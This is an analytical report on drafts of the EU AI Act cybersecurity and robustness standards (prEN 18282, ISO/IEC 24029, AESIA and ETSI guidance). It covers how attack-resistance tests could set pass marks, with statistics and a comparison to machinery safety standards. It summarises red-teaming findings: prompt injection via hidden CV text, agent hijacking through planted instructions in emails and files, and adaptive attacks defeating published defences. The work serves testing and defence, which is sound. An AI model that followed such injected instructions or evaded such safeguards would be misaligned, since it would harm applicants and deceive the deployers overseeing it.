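Clause 10.3, "Adversarial attacks or model evasion", takes up two to three pages. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the contents list of the German edition, numbers the subclauses slightly differently. Clause 10.3.2 covers prevention in the CEN version and detection in the German one, so anyone citing a subclause has to say which edition they mean.

Clause 10.6 covers threats related to generative models, including large language models, in less than a page. It has none of the five headings that structure the rest of clause 10. For a CV screener built on a language model, this is probably the most important clause, because prompt injection works only on systems that treat text as instructions. A clause this short could list the threats and refer to measures elsewhere in clause 10, but it has little room to set out separate defences for each one.

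Clause 11.5, on adversarial testing, has about a page for four subclauses: general requirements, identification of relevant attacks, test design and execution, and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. Those assumptions can decide the result of a test. An applicant normally knows nothing about the screener and can only submit a CV. But if the provider built the product on a model that anyone can download, an attacker can try thousands of phrasings on that model before sending one. A test that assumes an ignorant attacker would make such a screener look safer than it is. It is unclear from the title of clause 11.5.4 whether the draft fixes the assumption or lets the provider choose it.

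Other parts of clause 11 cover resistance to poisoning, confidentiality, the exploitation of models or algorithms, and "composite and red-team testing", in which testers act as attackers and may combine several methods. Clause 11.2 covers life cycle triggers, presumably the events after which a provider must test again. If replacing the language model is one of them, the clause would settle a point the Act leaves open, at least for providers who follow the standard.

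A pass mark would normally appear in clause 11.9, "Acceptance criteria". In the German edition, five other headings start on the same page, so the clause has room for only a few sentences. That is enough for a single figure covering all systems, but the same figure would be hard to defend for both a CV screener and a medical device. A table of figures by type of system would not fit. The clause most likely requires providers to set their own criteria in line with the risks they accepted under clause 9.3, but only the paid text can confirm this.

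Committee members face pressure from two sides. The Commission asked for objectively verifiable criteria, while *Wettbewerbsfähige AI-Act-Normen schaffen* (2025), by the German digital industry association Bitkom, complained that many of the AI Act projects were too detailed and that "homegrown European standards" would not fit with international ones. The paper came out a year before the enquiry draft, so its criticism applies to older texts. Short clauses on testing would partly meet Bitkom's complaint but make the Commission's request harder to satisfy.

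### What counts as an attack

The free sample includes the definitions, which matter because a test only has to cover what the standard defines as an attack. The table applies five of the definitions to white text in a CV.

| Term in prEN 18282 | What the definition requires | Does white text in a CV fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | A small change to a typical or expected input that causes significantly different, unwanted behaviour | Unclear, because "small" has no measure |
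| Model evasion | An attacker able to alter the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs | Yes, if the ranking changes |
| Direct prompt injection | Instructions that an attacker gives straight to the system | No, unless applicants can write to the screener themselves |
| Indirect prompt injection | Instructions that an attacker embeds in data the system processes later | Hidden commands fit, hidden lists of skills do not |
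| Data poisoning | Manipulated training data, or manipulated data that the system uses or retrieves while running | Possibly, if the screener searches a store of old CVs |

The draft's definition of an adversarial example requires "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input". This idea comes from image recognition, and the draft's only example is artificial noise in a picture. Engineers can measure how much each pixel has changed, but text has no obvious equivalent. Adding the word "not" to a sentence changes four characters, including the space, and reverses the meaning. Article 15(5) of the AI Act sets no size limit and covers any input designed to make the model err, so the draft's definition is narrower than the law's.

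Limiting adversarial examples to small perturbations may do no harm for the measures in clause 10.3, because the clause's title also includes model evasion, which has no size limit. The limit matters more in clause 11.5 on testing, whose headings mention only adversarial attacks. According to a note in the definitions, these attacks rely on adversarial examples, so on a strict reading a provider could test only small perturbations. The same wording affects whether an attack that changes only the style of a request counts as adversarial.

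The definition of model evasion, by contrast, is too wide. It would cover a hidden trigger that an attacker planted during training, which normally counts as poisoning. It also describes an attacker who "is able to" alter behaviour, whereas the draft's general definition of an attack, taken from ISO/IEC 27000, requires only an attempt. Testers need to count failed attempts to calculate an attack success rate, so the definition should cover them too.

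The draft also does not settle who the attacker is. Its introduction follows the Act and refers to "unauthorized third parties", while its definition of cybersecurity follows recital 76 and refers to "malicious" ones. An applicant who hides keywords because a careers website recommended it is unauthorised but hardly malicious. The definition of direct prompt injection mentions only "an attacker", and a note refers to input from users. A recruiter who prompts the company's own screener to ignore its safeguards could therefore fit this definition without being a third party.

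Article 15(5) mentions only training data when it refers to data poisoning, but the draft also includes data that the system uses or retrieves while it is running. This is sensible, since many products now look up documents before they answer, but it makes a planted document that contains instructions both data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. The provider might treat it under clause 10.1, which has five sets of measures and its own test, or under the single short clause on generative models.

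Some of the text also looks unfinished. One sentence in the introduction begins "It follows an approach, recognising that", and a word is apparently missing. The draft defines inference as reasoning from premises but then uses the word to mean running a trained model. A note on data poisoning quotes ISO/IEC 19761, a standard for measuring software size. Editors can fix all of this after the enquiry.

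### Objective criteria and justified alternatives

According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves its goal. The same sentence appeared before the draft was written, in *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*, the project proposal that the British standards body BSI put out for comment. DIN's page on the project gives a different scope without that sentence. This scope is undated, but its phrasing resembles that of the accuracy project opened in August 2026, which suggests that it is the newer version. If so, the working group may be dropping the claim.

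The draft's introduction gives four principles for interpreting it. Principle 1 concerns which systems the draft applies to, and Principle 2 limits it to risks specific to AI, which excludes conventional security. This is a large exclusion for a CV screener because, by the test Nolte and colleagues propose, most of the hidden text found in real CVs exploits a conventional security weakness in the text extractor. The provider would have to cover that weakness through other standards or its own evidence.

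Principle 3 allows alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", as long as the provider can justify them in the technical documentation. A rule like this is necessary because a company that rents its language model from a supplier often cannot retrain it on examples of attacks, a common defence called adversarial training, and has to filter the input instead.

How much this weakens the standard depends on what the objective criteria measure. If they require a result, such as a limit on how many places hidden text can move a candidate, the choice of technique hardly matters. But if they only check whether the provider has installed a named technique, a provider that replaces the technique also avoids the check. Principle 3 applies to "techniques, tools, and practices", which could include testing tools, so a provider might also try to justify replacing the test.

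Normally, a provider that departs from a harmonised standard loses the presumption of conformity for that point. Under Principle 3, it could depart from a measure, still claim to follow the standard and so keep the presumption. The principle's test is also less strict than the equivalence required under the rules on common specifications. Recruitment software needs no outside assessor, so it could go on sale without anyone independent having read the justification.

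Principle 3 may have no force because it appears in the introduction. The drafting rules that CEN and CENELEC share with ISO and IEC do not allow requirements in an introduction, yet this one states that users need to apply the document in line with its principles. The working group will probably have to either move the principle into a numbered clause, where it could add a condition of equivalence, or leave it as an explanation without legal effect.

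Principle 4 is easier to reconcile with objective criteria. It states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the draft does not guarantee protection against every attack. A standard for locks can specify how long a lock must withstand a drill without promising to keep out every burglar.

### The planned standard on robustness

Robustness against errors and faults will have its own standard, 18229-5, but little more than its title, project number and responsible working group is public so far. Two related texts give some idea of its content. The earlier joint draft on accuracy and robustness was to provide "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular sectors and applications, according to the scope reproduced by Serbia's standards institute. *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, a call for volunteers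 from StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that supports standards experts, said that the group was "urgently looking for experts" on accuracy and robustness.

StandICT.eu also publishes an abstract of the related standard on accuracy. It lists terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for all sectors, but mentions neither high-level requirements nor the method for adapting them. If the robustness standard follows the same pattern, its requirements will be firmer, but it will give companies less help in deciding what they mean for a system such as a CV screener. *Lost in Vagueness* doubts that horizontal standards alone are enough. Since the Commission's request separates accidents from attacks, the robustness standard will probably leave adversarial inputs to prEN 18282.

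### Advice from Spain's AI agency

Providers who cannot wait for the standards can use national guidance. AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, published a set of guides developed from a pilot project with companies. The guide on robustness is *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025). It is not legally binding, and AESIA presents it as a stopgap until the harmonised standards are available.

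AESIA recommends six steps. The provider sets robustness goals and metrics, plans experiments, runs them, analyses the results, interprets them and decides whether the system is robust enough. If it is not, the provider tries again until it reaches the goal. The documentation must state minimum acceptable values, and the provider must make it possible to alert a human operator or shut the system down if it can no longer guarantee them.

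In one example from AESIA's guide, a system helps the police recognise false crime reports. The developers take equal numbers of true and false reports, replace 5 per cent of the words in each at random and observe how much the system's answers change. The guide does not say how many answers may change before the system fails. A second example, similar to CV screening, is software that recommends employees for promotion. Some employees' records may be incomplete because of faulty data transfers, so the system flags any record with less information than average for staff to check.

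These are reasonable tests for accidents, but they reveal little about attacks. Someone who wants a false report to pass as true will look for the few words that sway the system, and a model that withstands thousands of random changes may still fail when those words are changed. For attacks, the guide mostly refers readers to a separate guide on cybersecurity.

The provider also chooses the metric and the minimum value, and one example allows it to set a threshold during development instead of beforehand. A company could then set the threshold just below whatever its system achieves. AESIA suggests the Hippocratic License and the RAIL licences under the heading of certifying robustness, but these restrict what people may do with software and do not measure how it behaves.

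### ETSI EN 304 223 and ISO/IEC 27090

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is one of two other documents whose names a buyer could easily mistake for that of the AI Act's cybersecurity standard. ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, wrote it, and national standards organisations have approved it, so it is a full European standard. However, the Commission addressed its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC, and following the ETSI standard gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15.

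prEN 18282 applies to a product and its provider, whereas the ETSI standard applies to everyone who develops, sells, integrates or operates AI, whether or not the system is high-risk. According to IoT Insider, the ETSI standard contains 13 principles for five phases, from secure design to the end of a system's life, and names indirect prompt injection among the risks. The earlier specification, ETSI (2025), also had 13 principles, divided into 72 trackable items. Some provisions of the ETSI standard are mandatory for anyone who claims to follow it, and others are recommendations. HackerOne expects the standard to influence audits and purchasing (*Europe’s New AI Security Standard*), but the company sells security testing and would benefit if it did.

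ISO/IEC 27090 gives international guidance on threats to AI systems, whereas prEN 18282 sets requirements. The enquiry draft of prEN 18282 cites ISO/IEC 27090 as a "DIS", a draft international standard that was not yet final, and uses its definition of data poisoning with small changes. Only the passages of ISO/IEC 27090 that prEN 18282 adopts in this way could acquire legal weight under the AI Act. prEN 18282 has no normative references, so it does not make ISO/IEC 27090 or the test methods in the ISO/IEC 24029 series compulsory.

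| Document | Purpose | State | Effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | Requirements on attacks, for Article 15(5) | Enquiry draft | Presumption of conformity once the Commission cites it |
| 18229-5 | Robustness, for Article 15(4) | Project without a public text | Presumption of conformity once the Commission cites it |
| AESIA's robustness guide | Advice to providers | Published in December 2025 | None |
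| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security for all who build or run AI | Approved European standard | None |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | International guidance on threats to AI | Draft when prEN 18282 cited it | None |

The security non-profit OWASP states that its free 383-page guide, *AI Exchange*, shaped both ISO/IEC 27090 and prEN 18282. Rob van der Veer, who founded the guide, is co-editor in the CEN-CENELEC working group on cybersecurity. In *OWASP's role in standardization*, van der Veer (2025) told OWASP's board that the group had approved a draft containing OWASP's framework, and that the Commission and EU countries had begun to review it that February. A provider could therefore read the guide for an idea of the defences the experts had in mind. It is a less reliable indication of what the enquiry draft requires, because the Commission found fault with the version under review and the working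 group then rewrote it.

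## What makes a robustness requirement testable?

The enquiry draft of prEN 18282 has a heading for acceptance criteria, the results a system must achieve to pass a test. A threshold under that heading, such as "no more than 5 per cent of attacks may succeed", would be testable only if the standard also specified which attacks to run, how often to repeat them, which inputs to use and what counts as success. Otherwise, two laboratories could both follow the text and reach opposite verdicts on the same product.

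ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Guidance for drafting normative documents* (2025), written for people who draft standards and regulations, separates requirements on the product from test methods and from the rules of the assessment as a whole. It lists comparable results among its five principles. Article 15 contains no test method, so the standard has to supply one. For resistance to attack, the requirement and the method together must specify the protected behaviour, the threat model (what the attacker wants, knows and can do), the permitted changes, the metric, the attack effort, the sample and the acceptance criterion.

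### From "resilient" to a test

Suppose a camera system reports whether a railway level crossing is clear or obstructed, and a standard says only that the system must be "resilient to adversarial examples". One laboratory adds random noise to ten photographs, sees no errors and passes the system. Another obtains a copy of the model, searches for the most damaging change to each of a thousand photographs and fails the system. Both have followed the clause, because it does not specify a test. The table adds the missing details one at a time, using invented figures.

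| Part | What stays open without it | Wording for the crossing camera |
|---|---|---|
| Protected behaviour | Whether a false alarm at an empty crossing counts as a failure | The system must not report "clear" when the image shows an obstruction |
| Threat model | Whether the attacker has a copy of the model | The attacker has a full copy and can alter images between the camera and the model |
| Permitted changes | Whether the attacker may simply black out the image | Each colour value of each pixel may move by up to 4 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255 |
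| Metric | Whether the laboratory reports the average change or the worst one | Share of images that the system still reports as "obstructed" under the worst permitted change |
| Attack effort | Whether one quick attempt is enough | Ten searches of 1,000 steps per image, then five working days to design attacks for this model |
| Sample | Which photographs, and how many | 1,000 images from 1,000 separate incidents, none of which the provider has seen |
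| Acceptance criterion | Where to draw the line | At most 38 of the 1,000 images may fail |

The combined clause reads roughly as follows. When an attacker with a full copy of the model uses the stated search effort and changes each colour value by at most 4 steps, the system shall still report the obstruction in at least 962 of 1,000 unseen images. Two competent laboratories testing against this clause could get similar results.

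This precision makes the requirement narrow. A grey tarpaulin over a stalled car or a sticker on the lens changes the image by far more than 4 steps per pixel, so the clause covers neither. A system could pass and still be easy to fool by the means a vandal would actually use. The set of permitted changes therefore has to come from the threat analysis, not from what is convenient to measure.

For language models, the protected behaviour is hard to define too. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that Chu and colleagues had used to compare ways of breaking a model's safeguards. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests on political activities; seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that answered all ten would have scored as completely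 unsafe, although only one answer clearly violated the policy.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a system still classifies correctly under the worst permitted change. One damaging change is enough for an input to count as a failure, however many other changes the system withstands. In symbols, let f be the classifier, S the set of permitted changes and x₁ to xₙ the test inputs, with correct answers y₁ to yₙ:

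robust accuracy = (number of inputs i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ in S) ÷ n

Leaving the input alone is also a permitted change, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour. This rate and robust accuracy need not add up to 100 per cent. Suppose a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 unaltered images right, and an attacker turns 190 of those into errors. The remaining 760 correct images give a robust accuracy of 76 per cent. The attack success rate is 20 per cent if the laboratory divides by the 950 images that were right to begin with, and 19 per cent if it divides by all 1,000. The draft third part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), instead uses the misclassification rate under attack, which also includes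 the 50 images that were wrong from the start and comes to 24 per cent. If the standard demanded "below 20 per cent", the system would pass on the 19 per cent figure and fail on the other two.

With language models the differences can be much larger, because a model may answer the same request differently each time. Most published attack success rates give the percentage of requests on which an attack worked, not the percentage of attempts, and papers differ on how many attempts they allow per request. Huang and colleagues, for example, reported that their method worked on 89 per cent of requests with Llama 2 13B Chat and an older method on 31 per cent. They generated 392 answers to each request for their own method and picked the most harmful, but generated only one for the older method. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that these figures cannot show which method is better. Similarly,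 a pass mark has no fixed meaning unless the standard states how many attempts it is based on. The program that judges the answers can also add errors.

### What a failed attack shows

A laboratory that finds a permitted change that fools the classifier has shown that the classifier is not robust on that image. If it finds none, it knows only that its search failed, because nobody can try every possibility. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, in which each pixel may change by up to two brightness levels in either direction, has 5⁷⁸⁴ permitted versions, a number with 548 digits. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an optimistic estimate. If the best search fools a classifier on 24 images out of 100, the classifier's true robust accuracy on those images is 76 per cent or lower.

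Formal methods treat the network as a mathematical function and try to prove that no permitted change to the input can alter the answer. ISO/IEC (2023), the second part of the 24029 series, describes three steps: model the system exactly, state the requirement as a mathematical property, and apply a tool that checks it. The tool returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Inconclusive results are common with faster tools, which replace the exact set of possible outputs with a simpler, larger set that is certain to contain it. If every point in the larger set gives the right answer, the proof is complete. If some points give a wrong answer, the result is inconclusive because the real network may never produce those outputs.

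A proof guarantees a network's behaviour, but only for a narrow range of inputs. The standard gives the example of a photograph that a network correctly recognises as a car. A tool might prove that the network still recognises the car for every rotation of up to five degrees. The proof does not cover a six-degree rotation, a darker version of the picture or another photograph in the test set. Guarantees for all possible inputs are easier to define when each input has a physical meaning, as in a system that keeps aircraft from colliding, because engineers can state which values can occur.

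Laboratories can combine proof and attack. Suppose a verification tool proves 60 of 100 images safe, attacks break 24, and the remaining 16 resist both. The true robust accuracy then lies between 60 and 76 per cent. With a pass mark of 70 per cent, the verdict depends on how the clause treats the 16 undecided images. A cautious standard would count them as failures, which would penalise providers whose networks are too large for the tools to verify.

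A CV screener is hard to verify for reasons besides its size. ISO/IEC (2023) notes that self-attention layers, which let language models relate the words of a text to one another, are the hardest part of such networks to verify. A proof would also need a precise set of permitted changes, which is hard to define for text.

The third part of the series covers statistical methods. ISO/IEC closed the vote on the draft on 28 April 2026, and its catalogue still lists the draft as under development. According to the draft, these methods can be applied across the whole input space and can find counterexamples, but unlike some formal methods they are not "sound", meaning that they give no guarantee. For a direct test, the provider must set a threshold beforehand and justify it, and the system counts as robust if the measured failure rate is below it.

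This comes close to a pass mark, but it has two gaps. First, as in one of AESIA's examples, a provider may set the threshold during development, in this case after a baseline evaluation. Second, the two-sentence passage on adversarial robustness proposes the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum change and names some standard ways of producing that change, but it doesn't specify the attack effort. Two laboratories could follow it exactly and get different results because one searched for attacks longer than the other.

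Part 1, an overview by ISO/IEC (2021), has much the same six steps as AESIA's guide, and it allows a developer whose system misses its goals to change the metrics or plan new tests. This is sensible in product development, but in a conformity test it would let a provider that failed choose a different metric and try again. A standard that uses this procedure would therefore have to fix the metric and the threshold before any results are known.

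### How many trials are enough?

A CV screener that resists hidden text in all 20 of 20 test CVs may still have a failure rate above zero. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which can be high even when p is not small. Statisticians therefore give an upper limit. The 95 per cent upper limit is the failure rate at which a test would show no failures only 5 per cent of the time. For n trials without a failure, it equals 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is more than about 20.

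| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Twenty trials without a failure are thus compatible with a screener that one hidden text in seven can fool. Small samples also make laboratories disagree. If a standard allows no failures in 20 trials, a product with a true failure rate of 5 per cent has a 36 per cent chance of passing at each laboratory. Two laboratories that draw their own test inputs will then reach different verdicts 46 per cent of the time, even if neither makes a mistake.

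The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 compares the measured failure rate with the threshold, and its passages on thresholds set no minimum number of trials. A product with no failures in 20 trials would therefore pass a threshold of 5 per cent, even though its true failure rate could plausibly be almost three times that. It would be safer to compare the upper limit with the threshold. The figure of 38 for the crossing camera comes from this comparison, since 38 failures in 1,000 trials give a measured rate of 3.8 per cent but an upper limit of just under 5 per cent. Under the camera's clause, a product with a true failure rate of 2 per cent would nearly always pass and one with 6 per cent almost never would. Laboratories would still disagree about products in between.

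Attackers also get more than one try. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The same is true if 100 applicants each hide a text in their own CV. A screener with no failures in 300 trials may well have a failure rate close to 1 per cent, so even that test cannot exclude a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them gets through. To show with 95 per cent confidence that 100 attempts have at most a 5 per cent chance of producing at least one success, a laboratory would need about 5,840 trials without a failure. It can run that many with automated tests on text, but not if a person has to design each attack.

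Chouldechova and colleagues put each of the plain requests from the earlier comparison to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, using no attack technique other than repetition, at a setting that makes the model's answers more random. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. The comparison had ranked this model among the safest, and most of the purpose-built attacks in it had scored below 60 per cent.

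### When trials are not independent

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent and have the same chance of failure, but real tests often violate both assumptions.

A laboratory might produce 300 test CVs by changing the names and dates in ten templates. The screener will probably treat all the CVs from one template alike. In the worst case the test contains only ten independent observations, and ten clean results put the upper limit at 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The crossing clause avoids this problem by requiring 1,000 separate incidents, because a thousand frames from one video would provide little more evidence than a single photograph. Repeating a test on the same input adds no evidence if the system always gives the same answer.

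Differences between requests matter just as much, and a report that gives only the average attack success rate would hide them. For example, two systems might each be tested on 100 harmful requests and have an average attack success rate of 1 per cent per attempt. On the first system, every request has a 1 per cent chance of working, while on the second, one request always works and the other 99 never do. After 100 attempts per request, the attacker would have succeeded with about 63 per cent of the requests on the first system and still 1 per cent on the second.

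A test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) falls between these extremes. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes how testers planted instructions in data that an AI agent would read, such as emails and files. The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. Over five harmful tasks, the average success rate was 57 per cent on one attempt and 80 per cent when the testers tried each attack 25 times. If each attempt had had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would have been almost 100 per cent. The agent evidently resisted some tasks far better than others, so neither the single-attempt rate nor a calculation that assumed independent attempts would have predicted the 80 per cent rate.

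A better prediction must model how the chance of success varies between requests. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves for values between 0 and 1. For large numbers of attempts N, the share of requests that have not yet produced a harmful answer then shrinks in proportion to N⁻ᵅ, where α is small when many requests have almost no chance of success. With α at 0.4, a value they use in a simulation, a system that withstands 100 attempts on half the requests would withstand 1,000 attempts on about a fifth of them. Under the formula with equal chances, it would do so on only one request in a thousand.

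Feng and colleagues used the model to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per request, with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with about twelve for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of two attack methods can reverse. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method was less successful than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The ranking of two products could reverse in the same way, so a test that allows one attempt might favour the product that is worse against a persistent attacker. A laboratory can check for this only if it records results for each request. The prediction holds only for the requests, attack and judging method used in the test, and Feng and colleagues warn that it may change if the requests do.

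### How defences hold up when the tester adapts

So far the attacker has repeated the same kind of attempt. A real attacker learns from failures and changes the attack. Developers often test their defences against a fixed set of known attacks, and the results can look almost perfect.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve published defences for language models with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had originally been published with attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Two of the defences had let through as few as 1 per cent of the fixed attacks in a public benchmark, but more than 95 per cent of the adapted ones. In a competition with over 500 participants, people found successful attacks in every scenario, while the fixed attacks had succeeded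 in none.

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. A provider of recruitment software could fairly object that job applicants do not have such resources. Nasr and colleagues argue more generally that nobody should call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it within a day. Which view should govern a conformity test depends on the threat model, and may differ between a CV screener and a border control system.

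Other tests with smaller budgets also found gaps, though smaller ones. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute raised the success rate against the Claude agent from 11 per cent with the strongest known attack to 81 per cent with the strongest new one. They developed the new attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on another, so the attacks were not simply tailored to the test tasks. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that a guard that held a fixed attack's success rate near zero failed in roughly one episode in three once the attacker adapted.

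*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several defences on two small models. With Qwen3-4B, the success rate of the strongest attack on each defence averaged 21.7 per cent for fixed attacks and 41.8 per cent for adaptive ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. These gaps probably reflect both the adaptation and the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases from a subset chosen for its vulnerability.

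Standard tools for testing image classifiers are much older, but they can also miss weaknesses. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) found that widely used attack suites can greatly overstate the robustness of one family of defences, because the suites all define the attacker's goal in the same way.

Some defences keep part of their protection against adaptive attacks. He et al. also present a new defence, against which each of six adaptive attacks succeeded in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, with averages of 2.9 and 3.8 per cent on the two models. This is a much better result than most, though the sample is small. If an attack succeeds in three cases out of 40, the measured rate is 7.5 per cent, but the 95 per cent upper confidence limit is about 18 per cent. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), the attacker had three rounds to refine each attack against a guard for AI agents. The guard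 cut the success rate from 43.3 to 8.3 per cent for attacks on privacy and data flows, but only from 53.3 to 43.3 per cent for the hardest type of attack. An average over all types would have hidden how little the guard helped against the hardest type.

Fixed test suites, lists of attacks that a laboratory runs unchanged on every product, are a problem for a standard because they measure resistance only to attacks that their compilers already knew. Failing one proves a weakness, but a product that passes may still be fooled by an applicant who rewrites the hidden text until it works. Once the list is public, providers can also train their systems on it, which improves the score without necessarily removing the weakness. Revising a European standard takes years, so a list printed in the standard itself would be out of date for most of its life.

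The result of an adaptive test depends on the tester's skill, but the Commission's reviewers want tests that others can reproduce. A standard could fix the conditions of the search instead of the attacks, by specifying the testers' access, their starting material, the number of attempts and the time allowed. *AutoDojo* (2026) takes roughly this approach and generates new attacks for each defence within a set budget. On some defences its attacks did worse than a blunt fixed command, and it warns that an attacker with more resources might do better than both. For each target, it treats the result of the more successful attack as a minimum for what a real attacker could achieve. A standard could similarly require laboratories to run both a fixed suite and an adaptive search, and to count a case as a failure if either succeeds.

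Two laboratories testing the same product would not find exactly the same failures. They could reduce the difference by first attacking the same reference system, whose weaknesses the organisers of the exercise already know. A laboratory that missed too many of those weaknesses would not be ready to test products. The certificate should state the search effort next to the score, because a buyer learns more from "at most 38 failures in 1,000 images after five working days of search" than from "96 per cent robust".

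## How did machinery standards make safety testable?

Long before AI regulation, European machinery law had the same gap between legal duty and test that Article 15 has. It forbids control systems that cause dangerous situations and leaves the technical detail to about 800 harmonised standards, a figure from the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). For a danger such as a switch wearing out, those standards turn the duty into a number that an inspector can check. The same calculation does not work for attackers, and the standard meant to deal with them was still in its final vote in October 2026.

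### Three layers

Machinery standards come in three types. The best short account of their legal effect is in the Department for Business and Trade's *Notice of Publication 0139/26* (2026). The notice is British, but British machinery rules still closely follow the EU's 2006 directive.

| Type | Subject | Example | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Principles for all machines | EN ISO 12100, on risk assessment | Not full if applied alone |
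| B | One aspect of safety, or one kind of safeguard | EN ISO 13849-1, on control systems | Only if a C-type standard or the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that the solution suits the machine |
| C | One category of machine | EN 1829-1, on high-pressure water jets | Yes, for the requirements it covers |

EN ISO 12100 is the only A-type standard on the British list. Under it, a manufacturer identifies the hazards, estimates the risk of each and reduces it in a fixed order: designing the hazard out, then adding guards or other protective devices, then warning users about the remaining risk. The roughly one hundred B-type standards supply the measurements and methods. C-type standards specify which of these apply to a particular machine, and they prevail where they deviate from A-type or B-type standards.

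Industrial robots show how the layers work together. The law requires a control system that does not create hazards. EN ISO 12100 requires the manufacturer to work out what a faulty robot arm could do to a person, and EN ISO 13849-1 defines five levels of reliability for the safety functions that prevent it. The 2011 edition of the robot standard, EN ISO 10218-1, required the second-highest level, d, unless a full risk assessment justified another. Level d means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The main question left for a manufacturer and an inspector is whether the calculation is correct.

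The arrangement depends on the layers staying consistent with the law, which does not always happen. In August 2026 the British department restricted the standard on water jets, partly because it did not adequately cover the reliability of the controls that start the water. France argued that a planned revision of ISO 12100 would allow alternatives to physical guards where EU law requires them, and the European Commission's expert group agreed that the draft needed work.

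### From a press guard to a failure rate

Consider a metal press with a hinged guard. Opening the guard must stop the ram and keep it stopped. If this safety function fails dangerously, the ram can move while someone's hand is under it. EN ISO 13849-1 became a harmonised standard in its current edition in 2024, which the Irish standards body NSAI called its machinery committee's most strategically important item that year. Its method starts with three questions:

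- Would the injury be slight and reversible, or serious?
- Are people exposed rarely and briefly, or often?
- Could someone notice the danger and get out of the way?

The answers give the required performance level. The last column of the table shows the average frequency of dangerous failures that each level allows.

| Level | Answers that lead to it | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
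| a | Slight injury, rare exposure, avoidable | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| b | Slight injury, and either frequent exposure or hard to avoid | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| c | Slight injury with both, or serious injury with neither | 1 to 3 in a million |
| d | Serious injury, and either frequent exposure or hard to avoid | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| e | Serious injury with both | Less than 1 in 10 million |

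A press can crush a hand, so the injury is serious. If the operator opens the guard only a few times per shift to clear a jam, exposure counts as rare, because the standard's guidance puts the dividing line at roughly once every fifteen minutes. The ram closes faster than anyone can react, so the injury is hard to avoid. This combination requires level d. If the operator fed the press by hand and opened the guard at every stroke, the press would need level e.

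The manufacturer then has to show that the design reaches level d, and does so by calculating the failure rate from the parts, because testing the whole press would take too long. By the rule of three from the previous section, a laboratory would need about three million hours without a failure, or more than 340 years, to show a rate below one per million hours with 95 per cent confidence. Suppose that one in ten of a certain type of contactor, the heavy switch that cuts the motor's power, has failed dangerously after 1.2 million operations, and that the press operates it 400,000 times a year. The standard's formula multiplies the first figure by ten and divides by the second, which gives an average of 30 years until a dangerous failure, or 3.8 dangerous failures per million hours. A press that relied on this contactor alone would reach only level b.

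A second contactor solves the problem if the two fail independently. In a simplified calculation where the control system checks both once a day, the chance that both fail on the same day by coincidence is less than one in a billion per hour. The remaining risk comes from causes that disable both at once, such as overheating in the cabinet. If one failure in ten had a shared cause, the rate would be 0.38 per million hours, which is within level d. The standard's own method is more elaborate and requires the manufacturer to score its precautions against shared causes, such as separate wiring, and reach at least 65 points out of 100.

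An inspector can check all of this. The supplier provides the component data, anyone can check the arithmetic, and a tester can pull out a wire or bridge a contact to see whether the press still stops. The resulting number can therefore be tested only through a model of how parts fail, which is based on decades of failure data.

### Why the calculation fails for attackers

The model assumes that dangerous failures occur at a constant rate, which is a fair approximation for relays and contactors within their service life. At level d, a thousand presses that each run 4,000 hours a year would together have between 0.4 and 4 dangerous failures a year.

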